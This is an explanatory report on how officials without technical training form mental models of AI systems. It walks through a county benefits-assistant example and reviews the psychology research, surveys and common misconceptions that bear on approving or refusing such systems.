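# How officials without technical training judge the risk of AI systems

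## Who approves AI systems, and what they are approving

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate documents, route school buses, read licence plates, answer residents' questions and help decide who gets a service. In most cases an official approved the system's use, and often that official was non-technical, meaning they weren't trained to inspect it themselves. An official here is anyone in a public body who approves, buys, regulates or bans a system, such as a county purchasing officer, an agency head, a minister, a legislator, or the administrator of a public hospital or school. These officials rely on a mental model, a working picture of how the system is built and behaves, to predict what it will do. Errors in that picture can lead them to wrongly approve or refuse a system.

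### Where the decisions fall

An approval decision is any official act that allows, limits or forbids the use of an AI system. Most systems go through several such decisions, at purchase, security authorisation, risk classification and renewal, and a few face a ban.

A procurement officer or department head decides whether to buy an AI system, usually with advice. Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of American cities about this process for *Procuring Public-Sector AI*. In San José, California, a department submits a proposal, privacy and cybersecurity staff review it, and the Chief Privacy Officer leads the risk analysis. Federal agencies must convene a wider group, with legal, IT, procurement, privacy, civil liberties and operations staff, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. But a good deal of AI never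 goes through procurement. Eslami and colleagues describe employees using free chatbots, cities receiving predictive-policing software through donations and academic partnerships, and vendors adding AI features to products cities already own.

Security authorisation is a separate approval. A security officer accepts the risk of running the system on the organisation's network and with its data. The officer considers intrusion, access and leaks, so a system can pass and still give residents wrong answers.

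A system's risk classification determines how much scrutiny it gets. In the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, reviewers consider whether the people affected can opt out and how severe the harm could be. Systems rated minimal risk need no further review. US federal agencies use a single category, "high-impact AI", which ML Strategies (2025) summarises as AI whose output is the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, health, or access to housing, credit and employment. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that agencies must test these systems before deployment and apply other safeguards, unless the agency's chief AI officer issues a public waiver. MeriTalk reported that the White House wants these officers to act as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who can waive a safeguard is also expected to promote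 AI.

Whether an AI system counts as high-impact can depend on a single phrase. Employment is on the high-impact list, yet in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are consistent only if supporting an evaluation falls short of serving as the basis for the decision. Whether that is true of a particular hiring tool depends on what the tool does and how the recruiter uses its output, so the classifying official needs to understand both fairly precisely.

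An AI system may have changed between its first approval and its renewal, so federal contracts must let agencies monitor performance and risk regularly, according to Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, added a contract clause for large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers may choose to add the clause to existing contracts, and that the government may suspend use of a model at any time.

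Bans come from higher up and need not involve any finding about how a system works. In early 2026, all US federal agencies received an order to stop using technology from Anthropic, an AI developer. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". Legislators and regulators can also forbid a whole class of uses before anyone proposes a purchase.

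### One question, followed through the system

In an invented example, a county's human services department is thinking of buying an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits and drafts eligibility letters for caseworkers to send. A software company, the vendor, sells the assistant. A second company trained the model inside it, and a third owns the data centre where it runs. This split is common enough that an earlier draft of the GSA clause, according to PubKGroup's summary, defined the developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider separately.

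A resident types: "I started a part-time job. Do I keep my food assistance?"

The question first passes through a filter, a program that blocks abusive messages or strips out identity numbers. The vendor usually sets it, though sometimes the hosting company does. A loose filter lets private data through, but a strict one may block a question from a resident who mentions violence at home while asking about emergency help.

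The vendor's software then assembles the text for the model. The text begins with the system instructions, a standing passage that the vendor writes and residents never see. It tells the model to be polite, rely on county rules and never promise a benefit. The vendor can rewrite this passage in an afternoon without the county noticing. The instructions are also less binding than ordinary code, because the model usually follows them but sometimes does not.

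The next step is document retrieval, in which the software searches the county's benefits handbook for passages on earned income and adds them alongside the question. The county controls the handbook, and the vendor controls the search. If someone left last year's income limits in the folder, the assistant may well quote them, and a better model would not fix that. Retrieval can matter as much as the model does. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a test in which adding retrieval improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent.

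The software then passes the assembled text to the model, a trained network stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Programmers wrote the rules of older benefits software by hand and could, at least in principle, trace an answer back to a rule. Training instead sets the weights by optimisation on data, and Eslami and colleagues stress that even developers cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The company that trained the model normally controls the weights and any fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights to shape the model's behaviour. At this step, the model can produce a fluent sentence about part-time work that nothing in the handbook supports.

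To produce an eligibility letter, the vendor's software treats some of the model's outputs as commands to other programs, called tools, which look up the resident's case, run the benefits calculator, and fill in the letter template. The vendor builds these connections, and the county grants, or should grant, the permissions. A tool with permission to read records can pull up the wrong person's file, and if it also has permission to write, it can alter that file. A second filter may check the result before the resident sees an answer or the caseworker sees a draft.

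The exchange also leaves a record. Lin distinguishes three things that people lump together as the system's "memory": what the weights retain from training, the text the model is currently processing, and stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and document collections. The weights don't change while residents use the assistant. The vendor and the host decide what the logs keep, which may include a resident's wages and address, and a developer could use the logs to train a later model unless the contract forbids it. The county therefore has to ask where the text is stored, for how long, and who may reuse it, rather than whether the assistant "remembers" residents.

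The company that hosts an AI system controls whether the machines stay up and which of its technicians can reach the data. Will reports that the GSA clause lets hosting, support and maintenance firms access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A county whose contract lacks such a term depends on the host's own policy.

Vendor updates can alter any of the other parts. After county staff test a system's letters in March, the developer may retire the model version that wrote them, and the vendor may switch to its successor, so a different model writes the letters in June. The GSA clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. The contractor therefore judges, at least initially, whether a change is material.

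The county's officials are approving the deployed system, although they will probably hear the model's name most often. The system consists of the model and its instructions, data sources, filters, tools, hosting, logs and users. Its architecture is the set of these parts, how they connect and who controls each one.

Lin argues that evaluators should test the whole configuration, and gives a medical example. In a randomised trial in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and the AI made separate assessments and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two. The doctors' accuracy reached 82 to 85 per cent,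 against 75 per cent with conventional resources. A hospital administrator who looked only at the model's performance by itself would have greatly overestimated how much it would help doctors in the first trial.

Responsibility is harder to divide than control. Lin also recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. A resident who receives an incorrect letter will likewise hold the county responsible, whichever company's part of the system failed.

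### What a mental model is, and which kind an approver needs

The idea comes from psychology. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thinking works by imitating events. Engineers could find out whether a bridge will bear a train by building it and sending a train across, but trying the design in thought first is cheaper. Craik hypothesized that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and uses it to test alternatives. He also recognized that a working model is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

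Forty years later the psychologist Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, applied the idea to machines. He distinguished between the machine, the accurate and complete "conceptual model" that a designer or teacher devises, and the mental model that a user actually has. He had watched people work with calculators, text editors and cameras, and found that their mental models were incomplete and unstable, and that they tended to confuse similar devices. The models could be inaccurate as long as they worked, and people kept adjusting them in use until they did.

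People can get by with a wrong mental model, as home heating shows. Many people treat a thermostat like a tap and turn it up high to warm the house faster, but it only switches the furnace on and off around a set temperature. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held this "valve theory", and thought it might serve them well from day to day. If the room gets too hot, they turn the dial down. The correction that Norman observed in users mostly does not happen for an official approving a benefits assistant, because they decide before the system is in use, may never use it themselves, and may hear of a bad letter months afterwards.

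An approver therefore needs to know more about an AI system than how to use it. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) point out that almost anyone can place an overseas telephone call, though very few people know how the telephone system works. To find out when knowing how a device works helps people operate it, they taught 40 people to use an unfamiliar panel of switches and lights. Half learned ten procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram of what the panel supposedly controlled, a weapon on the starship from *Star Trek*, which showed how power flowed between components that sometimes failed. This group then learned the procedures 28 per cent faster and acted correctly 80 per cent of the time in later tests, compared with 67 per cent for the rote learners.

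Studying the diagram helped on some tasks more than others. A week later, with everything working, the two groups did about equally well on the first standard procedure (99 and 95 per cent correct). When one particular component had failed, everyone who had studied the diagram got it right, compared with 63 per cent of the rote learners, but the diagram made little difference on several other faults. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a short teaching page, makes a similar distinction between knowing what a thing does, which is good for everyday use, and knowing its structure, which is good for dealing with breakdowns but hard to learn from use alone.

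Approving a system largely means foreseeing breakdowns. The county's officials have to predict what happens when the handbook is out of date or the vendor replaces the model, and they can't learn that, or where the logs go, from an hour of chatting with the assistant. The diagram in Kieras and Bovair's experiment showed how components connected but not how each one worked inside. This suggests, by analogy, that officials need to know a system's parts and who controls them, but not the mathematics of neural networks. The analogy is limited because the subjects operated a simple device from a correct diagram, and no vendor was changing the device out of their sight.

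A wrong mental model can make people too cautious or not cautious enough. Some of Norman's calculator users pressed the clear button several times on machines that did not need clearing, and one avoided the memory function for fear of wiping it. Even people who had studied a sound diagram could be too cautious, and were more likely than the rote learners to give up without pressing the firing button because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work.

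In the county, an official who believes the assistant can only repeat the handbook may let its letters go out unchecked, and a family can lose its food assistance as a result. A colleague who believes that everything residents type goes straight into the model's weights may turn down a system whose contract already keeps that data out of training. Residents are then left with the phone line they already had, and there is no incident for anyone to investigate.

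## How officials come to a picture of how AI works

Officials who have never studied AI piece together a picture of how it works from software they already know, their own use of chatbots, news, marketing, and colleagues. Researchers have tested how the general public thinks AI works several times, but they know much less about what officials believe.

### Where the picture comes from

Someone who has used case-management software for twenty years has learned that a program follows rules somebody wrote, and that a search returns a record somebody stored. Many people apply these ideas to chatbots. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyses the data. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45 per cent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent said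 it follows a script of prewritten responses. Another 6 per cent thought a person in the background writes the reply. Only 28 per cent chose the correct answer, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Asked how AI learns to write, a third said that programmers had written down the rules, an answer most common among older people.

The poll surveyed the public, so it doesn't measure what share of officials hold these beliefs, but it does show which analogies are common enough for an official to pick up. The lookup answer is also less wrong for some products than for others. The county's benefits assistant searches a handbook before the model writes a reply, so a respondent thinking of a product like that would have been half right.

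Using a chatbot teaches people what it is good for, but apparently not much about how it produces an answer. In the Searchlight poll, 86 per cent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Yet regular users did no better than everyone else on the question about what happens when a chatbot answers (27 per cent correct), and were no more likely than non-users to know that it can make things up. They did better on how AI learns to write, but people who already knew more may have been more willing to use it.

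An official's regular use of a chatbot is poor evidence that the official understands it. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing if everyone had to pick one answer or the other. Among people who use AI every day, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49 per cent. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't prove that daily use made anyone overconfident.

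One explanation is that people who are asked how something works answer an easier question, which is how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English uses the same words for both questions. Someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. An official who has drafted emails with a chatbot for a month knows how to use it, and can easily mistake this for knowing how it produces text.

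News and marketing affect what people imagine when they hear "AI", and the words they have for it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that Americans most often think first of chatbots, while about one in ten thinks of robots or science fiction. A chatbot is a poor guide to how a system that reads licence plates or scores job applicants works. The usual term for a model's confident falsehoods, "hallucination", also misleads some people. Of the Searchlight respondents, 21 per cent took it to mean that the AI creates images in its mind, and another 18 per cent thought it meant the system was overwhelmed by too many questions.

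Companies add their own vocabulary. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) collects examples, including OpenAI's comparison of its product to "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence" and Google's statement that its AI agents show "reasoning, planning, and memory". An official who reads "memory" in a brochure can't tell whether it refers to the model's weights or to stored logs, which carry quite different privacy risks. Critics can also mislead. Leach describes models as copying their training material and never learning or understanding. That description is contested, and an official who took it literally would not expect a model to write a sentence that nobody had written before.

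Colleagues are a less obvious source, because they often pass on confidence without an explanation. *Managing evidence in food safety and nutrition* describes a "community of knowledge", in which the people around us understand how things work and we fail to separate their knowledge from our own. In the county, the purchasing officer knows that the security team has reviewed the assistant and that a neighbouring county already uses it. But the security team looked at intrusion and data access, and the neighbouring county may have relied on somebody else's review. Everyone involved can feel that the assistant is well understood even if nobody has worked out how it might write a wrong letter.

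*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI may also feed a false sense of understanding, since people tend to believe they know whatever they could easily look up. Interviews with 16 people in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, reported by Yu and Talwalkar (2025) in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, suggest that acceptance of AI spreads through organisations. Some people in every field said attitudes to AI warmed with exposure, especially where the employer had adopted it. One said clinicians became more interested after their institution released a language model across the hospital. An institution's adoption of a tool is a sensible reason for clinicians to try it, but it teaches them nothing about the tool's parts.

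### The illusion of explanatory depth

People generally think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next, tried a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again on the same scale, the ratings were lower.

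People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people also judge more accurately how well they know how to make an international phone call. A likely reason is that someone who can't place the call finds out at once, whereas someone who misunderstands how the telephone network works may never notice. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices, so seniority probably doesn't protect officials from it.

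The illusion also extends to public policy. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans recruited online how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and sanctions on Iran. After participants each explained how two of the policies would work, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The drop was small but appeared for all six policies.

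Fernbach and colleagues also reported that explaining a policy made people's views on it more moderate, but this result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records two failed attempts, published in 2021 and 2023, to reproduce the findings. The 2021 paper found none of the key effects statistically significant. It would therefore be unwise to expect an official who tries to explain an AI system to become more cautious about it or less opposed to it. The fall in self-rated understanding is better supported, because Rozenblit and Keil had already found it with everyday objects.

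A second experiment by Fernbach and colleagues is more relevant to approvals. Some of its 112 participants explained how a policy would work, while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Those who listed reasons lowered their ratings of their own understanding much less than those who explained the policy, and the small drop came from people who couldn't think of any reasons. A reason can appeal to a value, a rule or a feeling, so a person can give several good ones without noticing the gap in their knowledge.

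Much of the approval paperwork covers why a department needs the system, how severe the harm could be, and whether residents can opt out. An official can answer these questions competently without being able to explain how the assistant produces a reply to a resident's question. If a colleague asks, the vendor can supply the explanation, and reading a clear explanation is much more comfortable than trying to write one. Officials in this position are like study participants who rated their own understanding but were never asked to explain anything. They may not discover the gap later either, because the wrong letters go to residents.

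In a simple, one-page version of the test, the county could ask its purchasing officer to write down, step by step, how the assistant turns "I started a part-time job" into an eligibility letter, and who controls each step. The failed replications are a reason not to assume that this would improve the decision.

### What surveys of officials have measured

The largest surveys of officials asked what they thought about AI and how well informed they felt. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected members of county, municipal and township governments in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Overall, 52 per cent said they felt inadequately informed to make AI-related decisions, and 30 per cent felt adequately informed. A majority, 57 per cent, thought they were unlikely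 to face such decisions in the next few years.

That expectation now looks doubtful. Eslami and colleagues found that a good deal of AI reaches city governments without a purchase, so some of these officials may have been responsible for AI without having decided anything about it. The survey is also more than three years old. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who say they understand the basics of AI rose from 50 per cent in late 2024 to 59 per cent in summer 2026. Officials may also have become more confident, whether or not they know more.

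The admission of ignorance in the Hatz survey probably does not contradict the illusion of explanatory depth, because the survey question was so general.

Officials can feel unprepared for AI in general and still be sure they understand the particular product they are assessing. Similarly, people who would never call themselves engineers rate their understanding of zippers highly.

Hatz and colleagues also found that support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the waves, and that the share expecting AI's overall long-term effect to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Neither figure measures knowledge, because an official can come to favour regulation without learning how a model works. Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys look at where policymakers feel least informed, including the technical side.

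State legislators are harder to reach. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) began *How New Issues Become Polarized* by emailing 7,355 of them in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. The sample was fairly similar to state legislators overall, with slightly too many Republicans, but people who answer an optional survey about AI may well be more interested in it than those who don't. The survey covered respondents' prior knowledge of AI, their involvement with it, and their opinions on its risks and on regulation. Respondents were given a definition of AI before the first question, so their answers can't show what they would have taken the term to mean. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few respondents could have based their picture of AI on using a chatbot.

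Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports an anonymous poll of the state's General Assembly on 2 March 2026, which drew 40 replies. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work and believed it made them more efficient, but 38 per cent were undecided on whether government should use it more. Forty replies to six questions are weak evidence, and none of the reported results measures what the legislators know. Still, the poll suggests that personal use is now a common source of legislators' ideas about AI, and the Rutgers results give some reason to worry about that.

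Public hearings show what legislators are told about AI, but not what they believe, since a legislator who repeats a witness's phrase may be doing so out of politeness. Leach analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that they used shared stories about AI's past and future to make some forms of regulation look natural and others infeasible or even anti-American.

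For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about the US Department of Defense as a buyer. The firms found the department attractive despite its contracting rules, though this may have had nothing to do with how well its officials understood AI. They preferred flexible, collaborative contracts that were awarded promptly to contracts with fixed requirements. Bowne recommends that the department train its people in AI as well as in commercial contracts, which implies a shortage of knowledge but is not a measure of it.

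### AI literacy and receptivity

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, though most people expect the opposite. In four polls, between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 senior executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the better informed.

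In seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI tended to be more willing to use it. In most of the studies, they tested knowledge with questionnaires of 17 or 25 items instead of asking people how much they thought they knew. Undergraduates who scored lower were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In another study, people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months. A comparison of 27 countries showed the same pattern at the national level.

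Tully and colleagues' proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. When it does something that appears to need a human quality, such as judging whether a joke is funny, they feel awe, which makes them more receptive to it. People who know more can see how pattern matching might do this without a sense of humour. The participants who knew less about AI were readier to use it, even though they tended to rate it as less capable and less ethical, and feared it more.

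The effect depends on the task. In the last study, Tully and colleagues varied whether the tasks seemed to require distinctly human attributes. When the tasks did not, the relationship reversed and better-informed participants were more receptive to AI. If officials behaved the same way, the less knowledgeable officials in the county would be keener than their colleagues to have AI write a sympathetic letter to a family that has lost its benefits, and less keen to have it do the arithmetic.

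There are good reasons not to rely on that prediction. The participants were consumers and students who mostly chose for themselves, while officials choose on behalf of residents and may have to answer for the result. The studies measured people's existing literacy rather than changing it, so another difference between the groups could explain part of the link. Their definition of literacy also covers good practice and regulation, so a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate understanding of a deployed system.

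*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* provides contrary evidence from hospital pharmacy services that prepare intravenous drugs. Patients felt they understood the AI service less well than the human one, and the study suggests that this may be why they trusted it less. The two results are compatible because one concerns tested knowledge and the other a feeling of understanding, and the Rutgers survey shows how much these can differ. An official who knows little but feels well informed might be receptive to AI for both reasons.

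Tully's paper suggests that businesses may benefit from targeting people with lower AI literacy and stressing how magical the product seems. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary with discussion questions, warns that this emphasis may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. The advice matters for procurement because a vendor who follows it has little incentive to explain the system's parts to a buyer.

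### The missing link to decisions

None of these studies compares what officials believe about a system's architecture with what they then approve or refuse. Yu and Talwalkar come closest, concluding that people may base their choices about AI on faulty beliefs and overconfidence in what it can do. One of their interviewees, who had a medical background, said that some decision-makers struggle to "judge what's a really good model". But only four of the 16 interviewees came from the public sector, and the study was about whether professionals choose to consult a tool their organisation already provides. The researchers did not check whether the interviewees' beliefs were accurate, or follow a purchasing decision.

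It would not be hard to test directly whether officials with a better picture of how AI works make better decisions. Researchers could give several hundred officials the same procurement files, some for systems that deserved approval and some for systems that did not. Each official would trace a resident's question through each system, and the researchers would record whether the official approved the system and on what conditions. The results would also show which errors in the officials' understanding affected their decisions.

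Without such a test, the case that officials make wrong approvals because they misunderstand AI rests on combining findings about different people: members of the public who misdescribe chatbots, experimental subjects who overrate their understanding, and officials who say they feel uninformed. The inference is plausible but may not hold in practice. An official who badly misunderstands AI may still reach the right decision because a lawyer insisted on a contract term or a checklist required a test. Officials may also have no say in the decision, however well they understand AI, as with the federal order against Anthropic's technology.

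## Common mistakes about what the model does

An official can misunderstand a model in many ways that make no difference to an approval. Five beliefs matter more, because someone who holds one of them will skip a useful check or worry about the wrong thing:

- the model looks answers up;
- it follows fixed rules, so a passed test stays passed;
- it learns from every conversation, or remembers nothing;
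- its safety training is a filter that someone could lift off;
- its explanation of an answer is a record of how it reached that answer.

Each of these five beliefs is partly true, which is probably partly why it persists. The belief that chatbots look up their answers was the most common account of how they work in the Searchlight poll of the American public, but none of the surveys of officials reports how many officials hold any of the five.

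### Lin's taxonomy

Lin sorts beliefs like these by the distinction each one misses. There are four distinctions:

- **Training and deployment.** Developers first train a model to predict the next token, but a system built around the model can do much more than that description suggests.
- **Distribution and sample.** A model could produce a wide range of outputs, and a user sees one of them.
- **Three kinds of memory.** These are the weights, the context (the text in front of the model) and outside stores.
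- **Competence and agency.** A system can do a task well without having beliefs or intentions.

Lin then describes six misconceptions, each with something true in it.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete | Its first training task is next-token prediction | Training and deployment |
| A model gives the average of the internet | Training fits patterns in a huge body of text | Distribution and sample |
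| A model just memorises its training data | It can reproduce some passages word for word | Kinds of memory |
| A model remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may keep other records | Kinds of memory |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate filters do exist | Weights and outside filters |
| A model thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

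To test the taxonomy, Lin applied it to the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE and two psychology associations, as they stood on 1 April 2026, and found passages that matched five of the six misconceptions. For instance, the American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI tool will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this treats all products alike, when they differ in where they store text, who can read it and whether anyone may train on it. The removable-filter misconception did not appear because the policies barely covered fine-tuning.

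The exercise shows how a misconception can get into a rule, though some of the readings are harsh. The association's warning, for example, is sensible advice for an author using a consumer chatbot. Lin chose the passages, and the paper is a conceptual analysis without data, so it doesn't measure how often officials hold these beliefs or whether the beliefs have ever changed a decision. Its closest example of official rule-making comes from the courts. After lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed case citations that an AI had made up, courts began ordering lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Some of the orders covered AI use in general, although the risk that prompted them was invented sources.

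### Looking answers up

A model produces each token from a set of probabilities rather than searching a table of answers. Suppose the county's benefits assistant has written "The monthly income limit for your household is". In this invented example, which treats each figure as a single token, the model might give this year's figure a probability of 80 per cent and last year's 15 per cent, because last year's appears on many pages in its training data. A reply with last year's figure would read just as well as a correct one, and it would not be a malfunction, because the same process produces both right and wrong answers.

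Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment showing that a model can do more than look up stored answers. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is. Inside the network, they found a step representing Texas and then a link from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas step with California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which would not happen if the model had stored the question with its answer. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short questions, so other answers may be closer to recitation. Models can reproduce boilerplate and famous passages.

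The same research suggests how made-up answers arise. Claude declined questions by default, but a familiar name in the question suppressed that default. This could happen even when the weights held nothing else about the person, and the model then made up a plausible answer. A model that lacks information may therefore still write a paragraph, unlike a database, which returns nothing when a record is missing.

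The belief that the model looks up its answers is partly right for products like the county's, which search the handbook. But the search adds steps that make errors more varied and their causes harder to trace, as *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) explains.

An approver who thinks the assistant looks up rules will ask good questions about whether the handbook is complete, who updates it and how quickly, but won't think to ask how often a letter departs from the handbook when the handbook is right. Suppose the resident with the new part-time job is also a college student, and the rules for students are in a different chapter. The search finds the chapter on earned income but misses the one on students. The model fills the gap with a student rule that sounds right, perhaps from another state, and the letter cites the county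 handbook. If the resident complains, the approver checks the handbook, finds both chapters correct, and concludes that the system works.

To find out, the county could run several hundred past cases with known answers through the assistant and compare each letter with the passages the search retrieved. Some cases should have no answer in the handbook, to see whether the letter says so. In many cases it probably won't. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a test by the Open Data Institute, which compared chatbots' answers with official British government sources. Many answers were correct, but quality varied, particularly on specialised questions, and the chatbots rarely replied that they didn't know.

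Models also make enough mistakes on American benefits questions that the letters they draft could be wrong. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test on the federal food assistance programme, the best model scored 76.93 per cent as of 12 October 2026. The top score on the version used in June was 71.7 per cent, and Vals AI concluded then that how models use their tools matters more than what they already know. These scores are for general-purpose models, so a county's assistant could do better or worse.

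The belief that a model looks up its answers mostly makes officials more willing to approve a system, but learning that the belief is false is not a reason to refuse. *Helping the Helpers* evaluated a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 per cent on average, and helped most with the hardest cases.

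### Fixed rules and passed tests

The model's weights don't change between questions, and the filters and the benefits calculator follow rules that programmers wrote. An official is therefore right to think that the model does not drift by itself, though a vendor's update can change it. But it is a mistake to conclude that the same question will always get the same answer.

One source of variation is deliberate. If the software always picked the most likely token, every resident in the earlier example would get this year's income limit. Instead, products often adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, then use them to draw a token at random. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Last year's figure would come up 15 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 3 per cent of the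 time at 0.5.

Setting the temperature to zero, which means always taking the most likely token, does not completely remove variation in a model's replies. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

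In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently AI models perform when they repeat a task. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Each model attempted each task five times, at zero temperature wherever the researchers could set it. The researchers scored consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

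Average consistency was low for every model, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the research tasks. But recent models stated confidence levels that matched their success rates more closely, and they broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. Two sets of tasks, one with only 26 items, can't represent everything a government might do with AI, and stronger models have come out since.

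Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. A county that tests a model with "I started a part-time job" therefore can't assume it will respond the same way to "I'm working Saturdays now".

A single successful test can also make an assistant look more reliable than it is. An assistant that answers a question correctly nine times in ten will usually pass a test that asks it once, but it has only a 59 per cent chance of answering correctly five times in a row. An assistant that gets 3 per cent of the letters it writes wrong still has about a 5 per cent chance of writing 100 test letters without an error.

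An official who learns all this may overcorrect and refuse any system whose answers vary, even though caseworkers' letters vary too. The county needs to measure the system's error rate on repeated and reworded questions and compare it with the error rate of the letters its own staff write.

### Learning from every conversation, or remembering nothing

People who believe that a chatbot learns from them have usually seen something that looks like learning. A caseworker tells the assistant that the income limit changed in October, and it uses the new figure for the rest of the conversation. It can do this because the correction is in the context, the text that the software sends to the model with every turn. The correction doesn't change the model's weights, so the next resident's conversation starts without it. The context also has a maximum length, so in a very long conversation the software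 may have to drop the correction even for the caseworker who made it.

Lin warns that people place too much trust in this apparent learning. An official who watches a vendor's staff correct the assistant may conclude that it will improve as caseworkers use it, and approve it without asking who will update the handbook. The same belief can lead officials to reject a system, as with the one who thought everything residents typed would go into the model's weights.

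The opposite belief, that the model remembers nothing, is accurate about the weights during ordinary use. But it can be badly wrong about the product, because software can put the contents of logs and other outside stores back into a later prompt. Lin places many of the privacy risks in these outside stores. An official who has heard that the model is "stateless" may approve the assistant without asking how long the logs are kept. Both errors can occur in the same office, where caseworkers expect the assistant to retain their corrections while the privacy officer assumes it retains nothing.

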